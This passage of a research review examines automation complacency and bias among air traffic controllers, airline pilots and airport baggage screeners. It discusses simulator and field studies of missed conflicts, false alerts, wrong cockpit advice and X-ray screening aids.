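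Parasuraman, who led the laboratory that found the effect in students, was also an author of both complacency studies. The results may still be right, but a team that expects an effect makes many small choices about instructions, timing and analysis that can help produce it, and an independent team might choose differently. Book chapters and conference papers also tend to get lighter review than journal articles. Riley worked elsewhere, but the chapter reporting those experiments appeared in a book that Parasuraman and Mouloua edited.

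The Army study is independent of that laboratory, and its aviators had about five times as many flight hours as the 1998 pilots. Flight hours did not predict the aviators' scores on the task, though a sample of 17 would reveal only a strong relationship. Ranes and colleagues measured how long the aviators chose to keep the automation on and how well the jobs went. They did not measure whether the aviators noticed when the automation failed, so the monitoring results come only from the less experienced pilots.

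## Air traffic controllers in a simulator and in live operations

Researchers have also studied monitoring by more experienced workers in air traffic control. In a simulator, fully qualified controllers faced a conflict that their computer aid missed. Recordings from working control rooms show how controllers respond to real alerts.

A controller who handles aircraft between airports watches one portion of airspace, called a sector, on a radar display. The controller's main duty is to keep aircraft apart, usually by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to break both limits at once. The controller finds conflicts by comparing positions, headings, speeds and altitudes while also talking to pilots and passing aircraft to and from neighbouring sectors, so multiple-task load is part of the job.

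*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two kinds of computer aid that US controllers have had for predicting losses of separation. The *conflict alert* uses each aircraft's present speed and heading to predict losses of separation in the next two or three minutes. When it predicts one, the labels of the two aircraft flash on the radar display. The *conflict probe* also uses flight plans and predicts up to 20 minutes ahead, so a controller can use it to plan.

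Both aids work by projecting each aircraft's path forward and measuring the distance between the projected positions. In simplified form, the rule for an alert is:

alert if D(t) ≤ D_min for any time t between now and the look-ahead limit

Here D(t) is the projected distance between the aircraft and D_min is the required separation. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 30 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other at 480 knots each. The gap closes by 16 miles a minute and reaches 5 miles in about a minute and a half, so a program that projects two minutes ahead gives an alert. But if one pilot is about to make a planned turn, the alert is false, because a program that uses only speed and heading can't predict the turn. A shorter look-ahead time would avoid some of these false alerts but leave less time to prevent a real collision.

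### A conflict that the aid missed

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two simulator experiments with experienced controllers at the "full performance level", meaning they were fully trained and could work unsupervised. The controllers had an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it.

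In the second experiment, the aid was imperfect and missed a particular conflict, which controllers were more likely to detect when they had no aid. This comparison is the standard test for complacency. Lack of skill can't explain the result, because the controllers detected conflicts for a living and did it better unaided.

Eye movements showed that the controllers who missed the conflict looked at the radar less when they had the aid, which may explain why they missed it. Years of practice at scanning a radar display evidently don't prevent attention from shifting away from an automated task. Because the comparison depends on one conflict, the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists in controllers than of how large it is.

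The professionals did worse with their aid, whereas Thackray and Touchstone's students did about as well with one as without. Critics of student experiments might expect the opposite. The comparison suggests that the demands of the task can matter more than who is doing it. It does not show that controllers are more complacent than students, because those students had only one task.

The simulation also used a proposed system called "free flight". Metzger and Parasuraman explain that pilots in this system would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take primary responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and step in only if separation fell below a certain value. In ordinary work, controllers approve routes and altitudes themselves, so they have a good idea of which aircraft will turn or climb next. Free flight takes away much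 of that knowledge. The controllers in the study were experts at finding conflicts, but none of them had handled this kind of traffic on the job.

The traffic was equally unfamiliar with and without the aid, so its unfamiliarity doesn't undermine the comparison between the two conditions, but it may have affected the size of the difference. Controllers are more tempted to rely on an aid that finds conflicts when conflicts are hard to foresee, so the same controllers might have monitored better in their own sectors with traffic they had directed themselves.

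### When an imperfect aid is still worth having

The two experiments together show that an aid can make controllers better at their job overall and worse at catching the conflicts it misses. Whether it helps on balance depends on how often it fails. If the aid catches a share r of conflicts, then:

overall detection = r × P(detection when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × P(detection when the aid misses)

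Evidence of complacency is not by itself a reason to remove an aid, because controllers may still detect more conflicts with it than without it. As an invented example, suppose that controllers detect 80% of conflicts unaided, 98% of those the aid points out and 50% of those it misses. With an aid that catches 95% of conflicts, they detect about 96% overall. With one that catches only half, they detect 74%, which is worse than having no aid. The aid improves overall detection only if it catches more than 62.5% of conflicts.

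Real break-even points are hard to establish. Rein and colleagues combined 12 experiments on imperfect automation from various fields and estimated that automation starts to help when about 65% of its responses are correct (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). Their measure also counts false alarms as errors, whereas the equation above counts only misses.

Misses and false alarms could affect controllers differently. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) compared an aid that tended to miss conflicts with one that tended to give false alarms. Their scenario was a variation on free flight in which controllers were responsible for ordinary traffic but not for the freely manoeuvring aircraft mixed in with it. They published a journal article on the work in 2010.

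The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. The aid that missed conflicts tended to do more harm than the one that gave false alarms, but the difference was marginal and could easily be due to chance. The controllers also felt more confident of managing without automation when the aid was imperfect than when it was reliable. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong with it, but this did not restore their performance.

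Some of that fall comes from losing the aid's help, not from complacency. If an aid stops pointing out conflicts, even a fully alert controller will do worse than with a reliable one. Complacency would mean doing worse than with no aid at all. Metzger and Parasuraman found this for the conflict their aid missed, so their study is the more direct evidence. Parasuraman is an author of both studies, so the finding has not yet been independently replicated with controllers.

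### False alerts in working control rooms

In control rooms in the 2000s, the main worry was that controllers paid too little attention to their aids. The NTSB reviewed 11 accident investigations from 2002 to 2006 and concluded that in each case controllers had not noticed an alert or had not acted on it properly. A mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006 led Federal Aviation Administration managers to ask for a study of what happens when an alert goes off.

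One suspected cause was the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who get many false alarms start to ignore true ones or respond to them slowly. In the terms used for baggage screeners, this is a loss of compliance. Some evidence suggested that controllers found their alerts a nuisance. At one facility in the 1990s, investigators found that somebody had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

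In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) collected computer records of alerts from 22 facilities, mostly selecting the sectors and hours with the most alerts. They listened to radio and telephone recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert to find out whether the controller had dealt with the situation. They could identify the aircraft on the recordings for 607 conflict alerts.

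Controllers made no audible response to 62% of the conflict alerts in the airspace between airports and 44% of those in the airspace around airports. Many of these alerts needed no response. Of the aircraft involved in alerts between airports, 52% had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights whose movements had been agreed beforehand. About 31% of the alerts between airports lasted for only one radar update, or at most 12 seconds, which is less time than it takes to give a pilot an instruction and see the aircraft turn.

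Of the 394 aircraft that received a response from controllers, 67% received it before the conflict alert went off. Most often the controller told the pilot where the other aircraft was and left both on course. When this advice came after the alert, the typical delay was 78 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues took the delay to mean that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, because they did not regard most conflict alerts as urgent.

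From these figures, the researchers estimated that as many as 87% of conflict alerts between airports, and 81% of those near airports, gave controllers no useful information. The first figure appears to be the 62% of alerts without a response plus two-thirds of the remaining 38%, where the response came before the alert. This estimate is probably too high, because an alert may prompt a controller to look at two aircraft and correctly decide to leave them alone, which the recordings would not show.

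The researchers recommended that the agency make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because frequent ones desensitise people. They based the claim about desensitisation on research in other fields, such as hospitals, and acknowledged that their own data did not show how nuisance alerts had affected the controllers' performance. In the larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, the agency's records contained no case in which a controller's error then led the aircraft to break the separation rules.

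There could still be a serious problem even though none of the 1,573 sampled alerts led to such an error. If one conflict alert in 500 did, a sample of that size would have about a 4% chance of containing none. The facilities had logged 36,705 conflict alerts in roughly a week, and the logs from the centres that handle traffic between airports covered only the two busiest hours of each day. One in 500 of those alerts would be 73 errors. The study therefore shows that ignored alerts seldom lead to such errors, but it could have missed an error rate that is low but still matters nationally.

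### A test for the cry wolf effect

A better test is to compare facilities with different false-alert rates. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) covers 495 conflict alerts from live operations at five US facilities that handle traffic between airports. The researchers used radar tracks to classify each alert as true or false and to see whether and when an aircraft changed course. They classified 45% of the alerts as false, with a range of 28% to 58% across facilities. An earlier conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports 497 alerts, 47% of them false, but its conclusions are the same.

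Facilities with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers there failed to respond to true alerts or responded more slowly. This is what one would expect if controllers can tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose controllers ignore every false alert and act on every true one. A facility where 28% of alerts are false will have 28% without a response, and one where 58% are false will have 58%, but neither has a cry wolf problem. As in the agency's study, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

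Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert program did not need substantial changes, which is nearly the opposite of the agency's advice. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Wickens and colleagues called an alert false if the aircraft were not going to lose separation, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues also counted true alerts about conflicts that the controller was already handling. Such alerts are redundant, but they give controllers no reason to think the system is wrong. The two studies may not be independent, since Wickens commented on the agency's data analysis and both used five centres of the same type.

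The negative result has two limits. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true, an average of 54 per facility, so the comparison would probably not reveal a difference as small as one missed true alert in 50 at the best facility and three in 50 at the worst. The comparison also included no facility with very few false alerts. If people lose most of their trust in an alarm by the time a quarter of its warnings are false, the comparison would have missed that change.

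The findings also may not apply where false alerts are much more common. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined a conflict alert system in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of its 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. Two true alerts in that time would give controllers little reason to expect the next one to be real, and would be too few for researchers to measure how controllers respond to true alerts.

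A simulation for the Federal Aviation Administration gives some evidence that controllers tolerate false alerts well. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) tested a conflict probe with eight controllers. Technical problems made its alerts less reliable than planned, but the probe still improved the controllers' performance when it appeared on the main radar display. However, the controllers complained that yellow alerts, which marked aircraft that might only come near the separation limit, were so frequent in the older version of the program that they were distracting.

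### False alarms and silent failures

The field studies and the simulator studies mostly measured different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other, even though controllers in the field kept finding conflicts for themselves and those in the simulator missed one they should have caught. The field studies measured compliance, which is whether controllers still act on an alert after many false ones. Metzger and Parasuraman measured reliance, which is whether controllers still search for conflicts when the aid is silent. False alerts give controllers a reason to trust the system less and search more, while an aid that has been right for a long time has the opposite effect.

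The way researchers chose the field cases also limits what the cases can show. Both studies began with a list of alerts and examined what the controllers did around each one. If the aid and the controller both missed a conflict, there was no alert, so the conflict was not on the list. The researchers therefore could not have found omission errors of the kind seen in the simulator, however common they were.

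The false-alert rate is a poor guide to this kind of failure. An alert system's reliability also depends on how it handles pairs of aircraft for which it gives no alert, so a system for which 45% of alerts are false is not 55% reliable. Rein and colleagues found that a conflict probe comfortably passed their 65% threshold if they counted every pair it had correctly left alone, and failed if they counted none of them. Most of those pairs were never going to come close, so a controller cannot use either figure to judge how safe it is to rely on the absence of an alert. That requires knowing how many real conflicts the aid misses.

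The best evidence from live work against complacency is that controllers acted before the alert in two-thirds of cases, which they would not have done if they had been waiting for the computer to find conflicts. The true proportion may be even higher, because a controller who separates two aircraft early enough prevents the alert, and the case never enters the sample. Allendoerfer and colleagues did not believe controllers relied too much on alerts at the time, but they thought overreliance could become a problem as the automation improved.

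Controllers are unlikely to become complacent about the conflict alert, because it gives only two or three minutes' warning, and a controller who waited for it each time would repeatedly face near-emergencies. Controllers still have to search for conflicts themselves, and the alert serves as a last check on that search. An aid that finds conflicts well before they become urgent can replace the search. Good monitoring with the conflict alert is therefore weak evidence that even the same controller would monitor well with the earlier aid.

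The field data also contain a hint of reliance. According to Wickens and colleagues, controllers relied more on the alert system and complied with it less when a conflict was difficult to visualise from the aircraft's paths. It makes sense to rely on a computer for the cases people find hardest, but a controller is also least likely to notice in those cases that the computer has missed something. This fits the suspicion that free flight, which makes traffic harder to predict, encouraged the controllers in the simulator to rely on their aid.

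The cry wolf effect was well established in other settings, and the agency's researchers had good reasons to expect it among controllers, but a direct test found no sign of it. Part of the explanation may be that controllers can check an alert against the radar within seconds and have the skill to judge whether it is true. Critics of laboratory research therefore have reason to be cautious about applying its findings to live work, since expertise and access to the original information may protect people from an effect that appears when they have neither.

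The same protection is less useful when an aid misses a conflict. A controller who could recognise the conflict immediately must still look at it, and nothing on the screen prompts them to. To find out how often controllers overlook such conflicts in live operations, researchers would have to sample conflicts rather than alerts, including conflicts that the aid missed and the controller caught in time. They would then need to compare how well controllers detect similar conflicts in sectors with and without the aid.

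## Airline pilots given false warnings and wrong advice

An airline pilot who gets an engine warning can check it against other instruments within seconds, much as a controller can check an alert against the radar. Controllers in live operations seemed to make good use of such checks, but airline pilots did not in the best-known simulator experiment on wrong advice in the cockpit.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. Each pilot flew alone in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a cockpit's functions. According to Aviation Today, the route was Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400.

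The experimenters planted several automation failures in the flight, three of which came without any warning. In these three, the system loaded a new altitude wrongly, made a heading change incorrectly and set the radio to the wrong frequency. Pilots could find each mistake by comparing the displays with the instructions from air traffic control, but many did not. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives omission error rates of up to 55%.

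The remaining failure was a false message from the engine alerting system that an engine was on fire. Five other indicators showed no fire, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots of these indicators before the flight. Every pilot shut the engine down (Aviation Today says "virtually all"). In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

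### Remembering signs that were not there

When the pilots explained their decision, they cited signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports it in this experiment and a later one with two-pilot crews. It may explain the gap between what the pilots did and what they said they would do, because a pilot who remembers a second indicator would believe they had followed the rule.

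Mosier's explanation is that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. A pilot who has learned which readings accompany an engine fire may believe they are all present when only the message appears. A novice who hasn't learned these patterns can't make that mistake, so experience could make automation bias worse in this way. But the pilots described the indicators only after the event, and they may have constructed the memory later to make sense of what they had done. If so, it reveals little about why they shut the engine down.

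Phantom memories also make incident reports harder to interpret. A crew that acted on a false warning alone could sincerely report that other instruments had confirmed it, and an analyst would then have no reason to suspect automation bias.

The experimenters tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

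### The student version

In 1999, the same research group published a comparable experiment with students. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

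The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid lowered detection by about 38 percentage points. (Skitka also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six make it 59%.) The aid gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, or 65%, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

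Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Metzger and Parasuraman found the same combination in controllers. As in the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, the aid did not help the students with the task they still did by hand, which was following the target.

The error percentages in the two experiments measure different things, so the professionals' higher figures don't necessarily mean they performed worse than the students. The professionals made up to 55% omission errors and 100% commission errors, compared with 41% and 65% for the students.

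The pilots were not tested in a manual condition, so we don't know how often they would have missed a wrong altitude they had set themselves. A wrongly loaded altitude is also harder to notice than a gauge in the red zone. If the pilots would have missed half of such mistakes anyway, automation raised their omission rate by 5 percentage points, but if they would have missed 3%, as the students did with their gauges, it raised the rate by 52 points.

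The commission figures differ even more in what was at stake. A student who ignored a correct instruction lost a point in a computer task, whereas a pilot who ignores a real engine fire may lose the aircraft. Shutting down a healthy engine is also dangerous, but airliners can fly without one of their engines. If a pilot has to decide on the message alone, the sensible rule is:

shut down if p × F > (1 − p) × S

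Here p is the probability that the fire is real, F is how bad it is to ignore a real fire, and S is how bad it is to shut down a healthy engine. If ignoring a real fire is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, it is right to shut the engine down even when the chance of a real fire is only 1%. Perfectly rational pilots with no other information would all shut it down.

Some of Skitka's other results suggest that people prefer to act when inaction could be disastrous, whether or not the warning comes from a computer. In one study, participants read about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Either the computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges indicated no problem, or the other way round, and participants knew how reliable each source was. They leaned towards shutting the reactor down, especially when a mistake could release radioactivity, regardless of how reliable the source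 recommending it was. This preference may explain part of the fire result.

The formula does not fully explain what the pilots did, because it applies to a pilot who can't find out more, and these pilots had five other indicators to look at. By their own account, the right decision was to leave the engine running. In the written scenarios, people who had both the computer's advice and the gauge readings in front of them showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that commission errors happen mostly because people don't look at the other information, not because they look at it and dismiss it.

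The simulator may also have contributed. Unlike the students, airline pilots regularly practise engine fires in simulators, where a fire warning usually means that the instructor has started a simulated fire. This experience gives them good reason to believe the message, and they might be more sceptical in a real aircraft.

### A second crew member

The pilots in the 1998 experiment had no colleague to check their work, so Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001) tested 48 experienced pilots in crews of two. The errors and phantom memories persisted. Neither training about automation bias nor an on-screen prompt to verify the automation's information had an effect.

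The finding about the second pilot is weaker than it sounds because, as Skitka notes, the experiment had no group of pilots flying alone. The crews can only be compared with solo pilots from earlier work. The finding about training comes from only 24 crews (48 pilots), split into trained and untrained groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful but moderate effect.

In a parallel experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a task like the one from 1999. In each pair, one student operated the controls. The other helped watch the displays while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Pairs were as likely as solo students to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

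On average, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each miss 31% and their misses are independent, both should miss an event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). A comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals would have clearly shown a benefit that large, although it might not have shown a small one. The second student evidently did not act as an independent check. Each student may have relied on the other as well as on the aid, or both may have missed the same events because the aid alerted neither of them.

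Training had a clearer effect on the students than on the pilots. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those given the standard instructions. Only telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. None of these measures reduced omission errors. This may be because nothing prompts a trained person to check when the aid misses an event, whereas a wrong instruction can itself prompt a check.

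These results don't show that pilots are harder to train than students. The student study had twice as many crews, as well as individuals, and gave everyone six wrong instructions. Pilots also learn how to respond to a fire warning through years of practice, which a short talk about automation bias may not change. The pilots' errors are more awkward for critics of the student research, because airlines train crews to cross-check each other and nobody had taught the student pairs to do so.

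### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Neither pilot study shows how often pilots would have made the same mistake without the automation. Two other kinds of simulator study do include that comparison.

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared airline crews using a paper checklist with crews using electronic ones when an engine problem required a shutdown. The most automated version sensed whether the crew had completed a step. Of the crews using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using paper.

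People often cite these percentages, but they seem to come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what is probably the same simulation, in which 12 crews from one airline flew a four-leg trip with one of three checklists. If four crews used each checklist, then three crews went wrong with the automated checklist and one with the checklist it was compared with. Even if the type of checklist made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance that at least three of the four crews that went wrong were in the automated group.

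The study also gives reason to doubt that automation was the problem. Mosier and her co-authors found similar drawbacks when crews did the steps from memory, without a checklist. They concluded that making a procedure more automatic, whether by automating the checklist or by having crews memorise the steps, discourages crews from gathering information. A pilot who knows a procedure by heart may stop looking at the engine instruments for much the same reason as a pilot whose checklist is ticked off automatically.

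The icing studies are stronger. Ice on the wings or tail can cause a stall, in which the surface suddenly stops producing enough lift. The pilot should lower the nose to recover from a wing stall but pull back to recover from a tail stall, so wrong advice about where the ice is can turn a recoverable problem into a crash.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

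This study makes the standard comparison for wrong advice with skilled people, but with nine pilots in each group, the size of the effect remains uncertain. The result for unfamiliar icing resembles what Wickens and colleagues found with controllers, who relied more on their alert system when a conflict was hard to visualise. In both cases, expertise seems to protect people best in situations they know well, where they least need an aid.

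McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a possible remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the icing aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence in its current judgment. Pilots with the updates had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This fits the earlier finding that students monitored better when they expected low reliability. Much of the pilots' apparent overreliance may therefore come from not knowing when the aid is likely to be wrong, which designers can change.

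### What airline pilots look at

Airline pilots also have to keep track of the automation's modes. An autopilot can descend at a fixed speed, at a fixed angle or along a programmed path, and the same number can mean different things in different modes. In the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which Mosier discusses, the crew apparently intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the mode the autopilot was in, the setting meant 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain.

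Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long flight in a full-scope simulator. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify the modes they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at a mode indication but did not take in what it meant for the aircraft, much like the students who missed failures on a display in the middle of the screen.

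Some of this may not have been complacency. A pilot who watches altitude and speed is monitoring the automation's effects, and will usually notice a wrong mode once the aircraft does something unexpected. This catches the error later than ideal, but may be a reasonable use of limited attention. Sarter and colleagues also attributed some of the problem to gaps in the pilots' understanding of the modes and to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see. Checking a mode's name more often won't much help a pilot who doesn't know what the mode does.

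Other simulator research suggests that automation can draw pilots' thoughts away from the flight. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an approach and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots were more inclined to think about unrelated matters than to plan ahead. This may help explain why, when automation took over one task, students in several experiments did no better at the others.

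### What airline pilots report about themselves

In a survey by Hemant Bhana (AeroSafety World, 2010), 273 pilots at one US airline reported how often they carried out particular checks. Their answers were mostly reassuring. For example, 89% said they checked the programmed route against the flight plan or clearance at least 86% of the time.

The answers varied with the airline's written procedures. Its manual had an instruction in bold type for both pilots to be aware of the automation's mode during all phases of flight, and 95% said they checked the mode during manoeuvres more than 60% of the time. The manual had very little about checking the mode after an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, and only 46% said they checked it that often in those cases. Bhana concluded that clear procedures can reduce complacency.

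That may be true, and it would be an important difference from laboratories, where students get only a few minutes of instructions. But pilots who know what the manual requires also know the right answer to the survey question, so the same pattern could appear if procedures changed only what pilots report. The survey was anonymous, so pilots had no reason to fear punishment, but they could still have wanted to think well of themselves. The pilots in the fire experiment sincerely endorsed a rule they had just broken, and those in the eye-tracking study often failed to make the kind of mode check that Bhana's respondents said they nearly always made. The eye-tracking pilots and Bhana's respondents flew for different employers in different years, so the contrast doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong about themselves.

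The sample was also only about 4.5% of the airline's pilots. Bhana gives a margin of error of 5.8%, but this covers only chance variation in who was sampled. If conscientious pilots were more willing to fill in a questionnaire about complacency, the true rates of checking would be lower than the survey found.

The answers were less flattering on the use of "raw data", the direct readings from navigation instruments that pilots can compare with the computer's route. For one kind of departure route, 35% of respondents said they backed up the computer's guidance with raw data or mental calculation no more than 30% of the time. The manual required this only under certain conditions, in language that Bhana considered too complex. Comments from other pilots in AeroSafety World (2010) support this finding. One, a line check airman who assesses colleagues on ordinary flights, wrote that most of them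 "do not back up the automation with raw data". This is one person's impression, but it comes from watching other pilots, who probably take more care than usual when an assessor is in the cockpit.

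## Airport baggage screeners and novices using the same aid

Comparisons between pilots and students have mostly used separate experiments with different tasks. In baggage screening, experimenters can give professionals and complete novices the same images and aid. Studies of radiologists also compare levels of experience, but usually among people with medical training.

Airport screeners have a few seconds to clear each X-rayed cabin bag or send it to a second search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. Many checkpoints have an aid that puts a red frame around possible explosives, and newer aids also mark guns and knives. At some airports, every marked bag goes straight to the second search. At others, the screener first judges whether the mark is right, and may wrongly dismiss a true alarm.

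### The same aid for screeners and students

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students who had never screened a bag. The screeners had worked in the job for about 16 months on average. Half of each group had an aid.

Everyone judged 265 images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. The images were greyscale because students don't know what the colours in real X-ray images mean. People with the aid could switch at any time between no help, a general warning that the bag contained a weapon, and a red frame around the suspected weapon.

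The aid was correct on 75% of the images, and it warned about every bag that contained a weapon. It failed either by warning about a harmless bag or by making a "miscue", in which the bag contained a weapon but the aid marked something else. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

The share of weapons found is a poor measure of skill, because someone who flags every bag will find them all. The researchers therefore used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which also takes false alarms into account:

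d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bags with a weapon that the person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A screener who flags 84% of the bags with weapons and 16% of the harmless bags has a d′ of about 2. A screener who flags 93% and 31% also has a d′ of about 2 (1.48 + 0.50). The second screener finds more weapons only because they are more willing to flag bags, and both are about equally good at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

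The screeners' d′ was 2.29 without the aid and 2.33 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students improved from 1.15 to 1.49 but remained far behind the screeners. The difference between the two gains just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The evidence that students gained more was clearer for locating the weapon, where students improved from 42% to 57% and screeners from 74% to 78%.

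The aid did change what the screeners did, even though their d′ hardly moved. Both groups became readier to flag bags. The published averages imply that screeners found roughly 84% of the weapons with the aid and 76% without it, while their false alarms rose from about 6% to 9%. (The paper's discussion describes this shift the other way round, as fewer bags flagged, but its formula and figures imply more.)

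### Following an aid without being harmed by it

The screeners followed the aid more than the students did on both measures, although Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the opposite. Screeners flagged the bag after 76% of the aid's warnings (compliance), compared with 58% for students. When the aid indicated no weapon, screeners cleared the bag 96% of the time (reliance), compared with 88% for students.

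The researchers suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own judgment, while students used it as a guide, but they didn't ask the participants. A simpler reason to doubt that the screeners were more deferential is that the measures count agreement with the aid, and a skilled person will often agree with a fairly accurate aid without paying it any attention.

The groups without an aid show how much agreement to expect from skill alone. If the aid's failures were split evenly between false alarms and miscues, 80% of its warnings were for bags with weapons. Unaided screeners flagged about 76% of such bags and 6% of harmless ones, so their own judgements would have matched about 62% of the warnings (0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 6). For unaided students the figure is about 41%. This 21-point gap is slightly larger than the 18-point gap between the groups that had the aid, so skill can explain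 all of the screeners' extra compliance.

Another reason the screeners' high reliance was harmless is that this aid never missed a weapon, so nobody could make an omission error by trusting it when it indicated no weapon. The experiment is good evidence about who benefits from an aid, but it can't show whether screeners would notice an aid's misses. The main experiments tested this in students and controllers.

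Screeners and students reported similar trust in the aid, about 4 out of 7. Students who trusted it more also complied more, but there was no such relationship among the screeners. That analysis included only 12 screeners, because three had left the aid switched off throughout, so it could have missed even a fairly strong link. A later study of 59 screeners also found no significant link between trust and either compliance or reliance. Trust questionnaires are therefore a weak basis for judging which professionals are complacent.

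### Explosives and false alarms

Explosives are harder to recognise than guns and knives, which have familiar shapes. Screeners learn to recognise the battery, detonator and wires of a complete bomb, but a bare explosive can look like harmless organic material.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners from two airports. The experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without help, and an aid improved only their detection of bare explosives. The less experienced screeners detected both better with the aid. This resembles the contrast between screeners and students, although the two groups of screeners also differed in their familiarity with such aids.

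Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 screeners explosives aids that differed in how much they caught and how often they gave false alarms. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre, gives the figures:

| Aid | Explosives it marked | Harmless bags it marked | Share of its alarms that were right | Share of its alarms that screeners followed |
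|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, but they didn't always follow the correct ones. With the first of the aids, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so they found fewer of these explosives than the aid did alone. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry wolf effect.

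Air traffic controllers showed no sign of that effect, perhaps because they could check an alert against the radar. This explanation fits the screeners, who followed alarms more often for complete bombs, which they could recognise, than for bare explosives. Expertise seems to protect people from the effects of false alarms only if they can tell which alarms are false.

Alarms at a real checkpoint are wrong much more often. According to CASRA, only 1% to 2% of images there contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for tests and training. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of alarms from the first aid would be right. Screeners who complied with alarms only as often as they were right would dismiss almost all of them, so the researchers recommend sending every marked bag to the second search.

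### Bombs that the aid did not mark

The 2020 study also contains some evidence against complacency. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs, depending on the aid. One aid marked only 21% of them, so even if the screeners using it found every marked bomb, they must also have found at least 73% of the unmarked ones. However, people have little reason to stop searching for themselves when an aid misses about four bombs in five.

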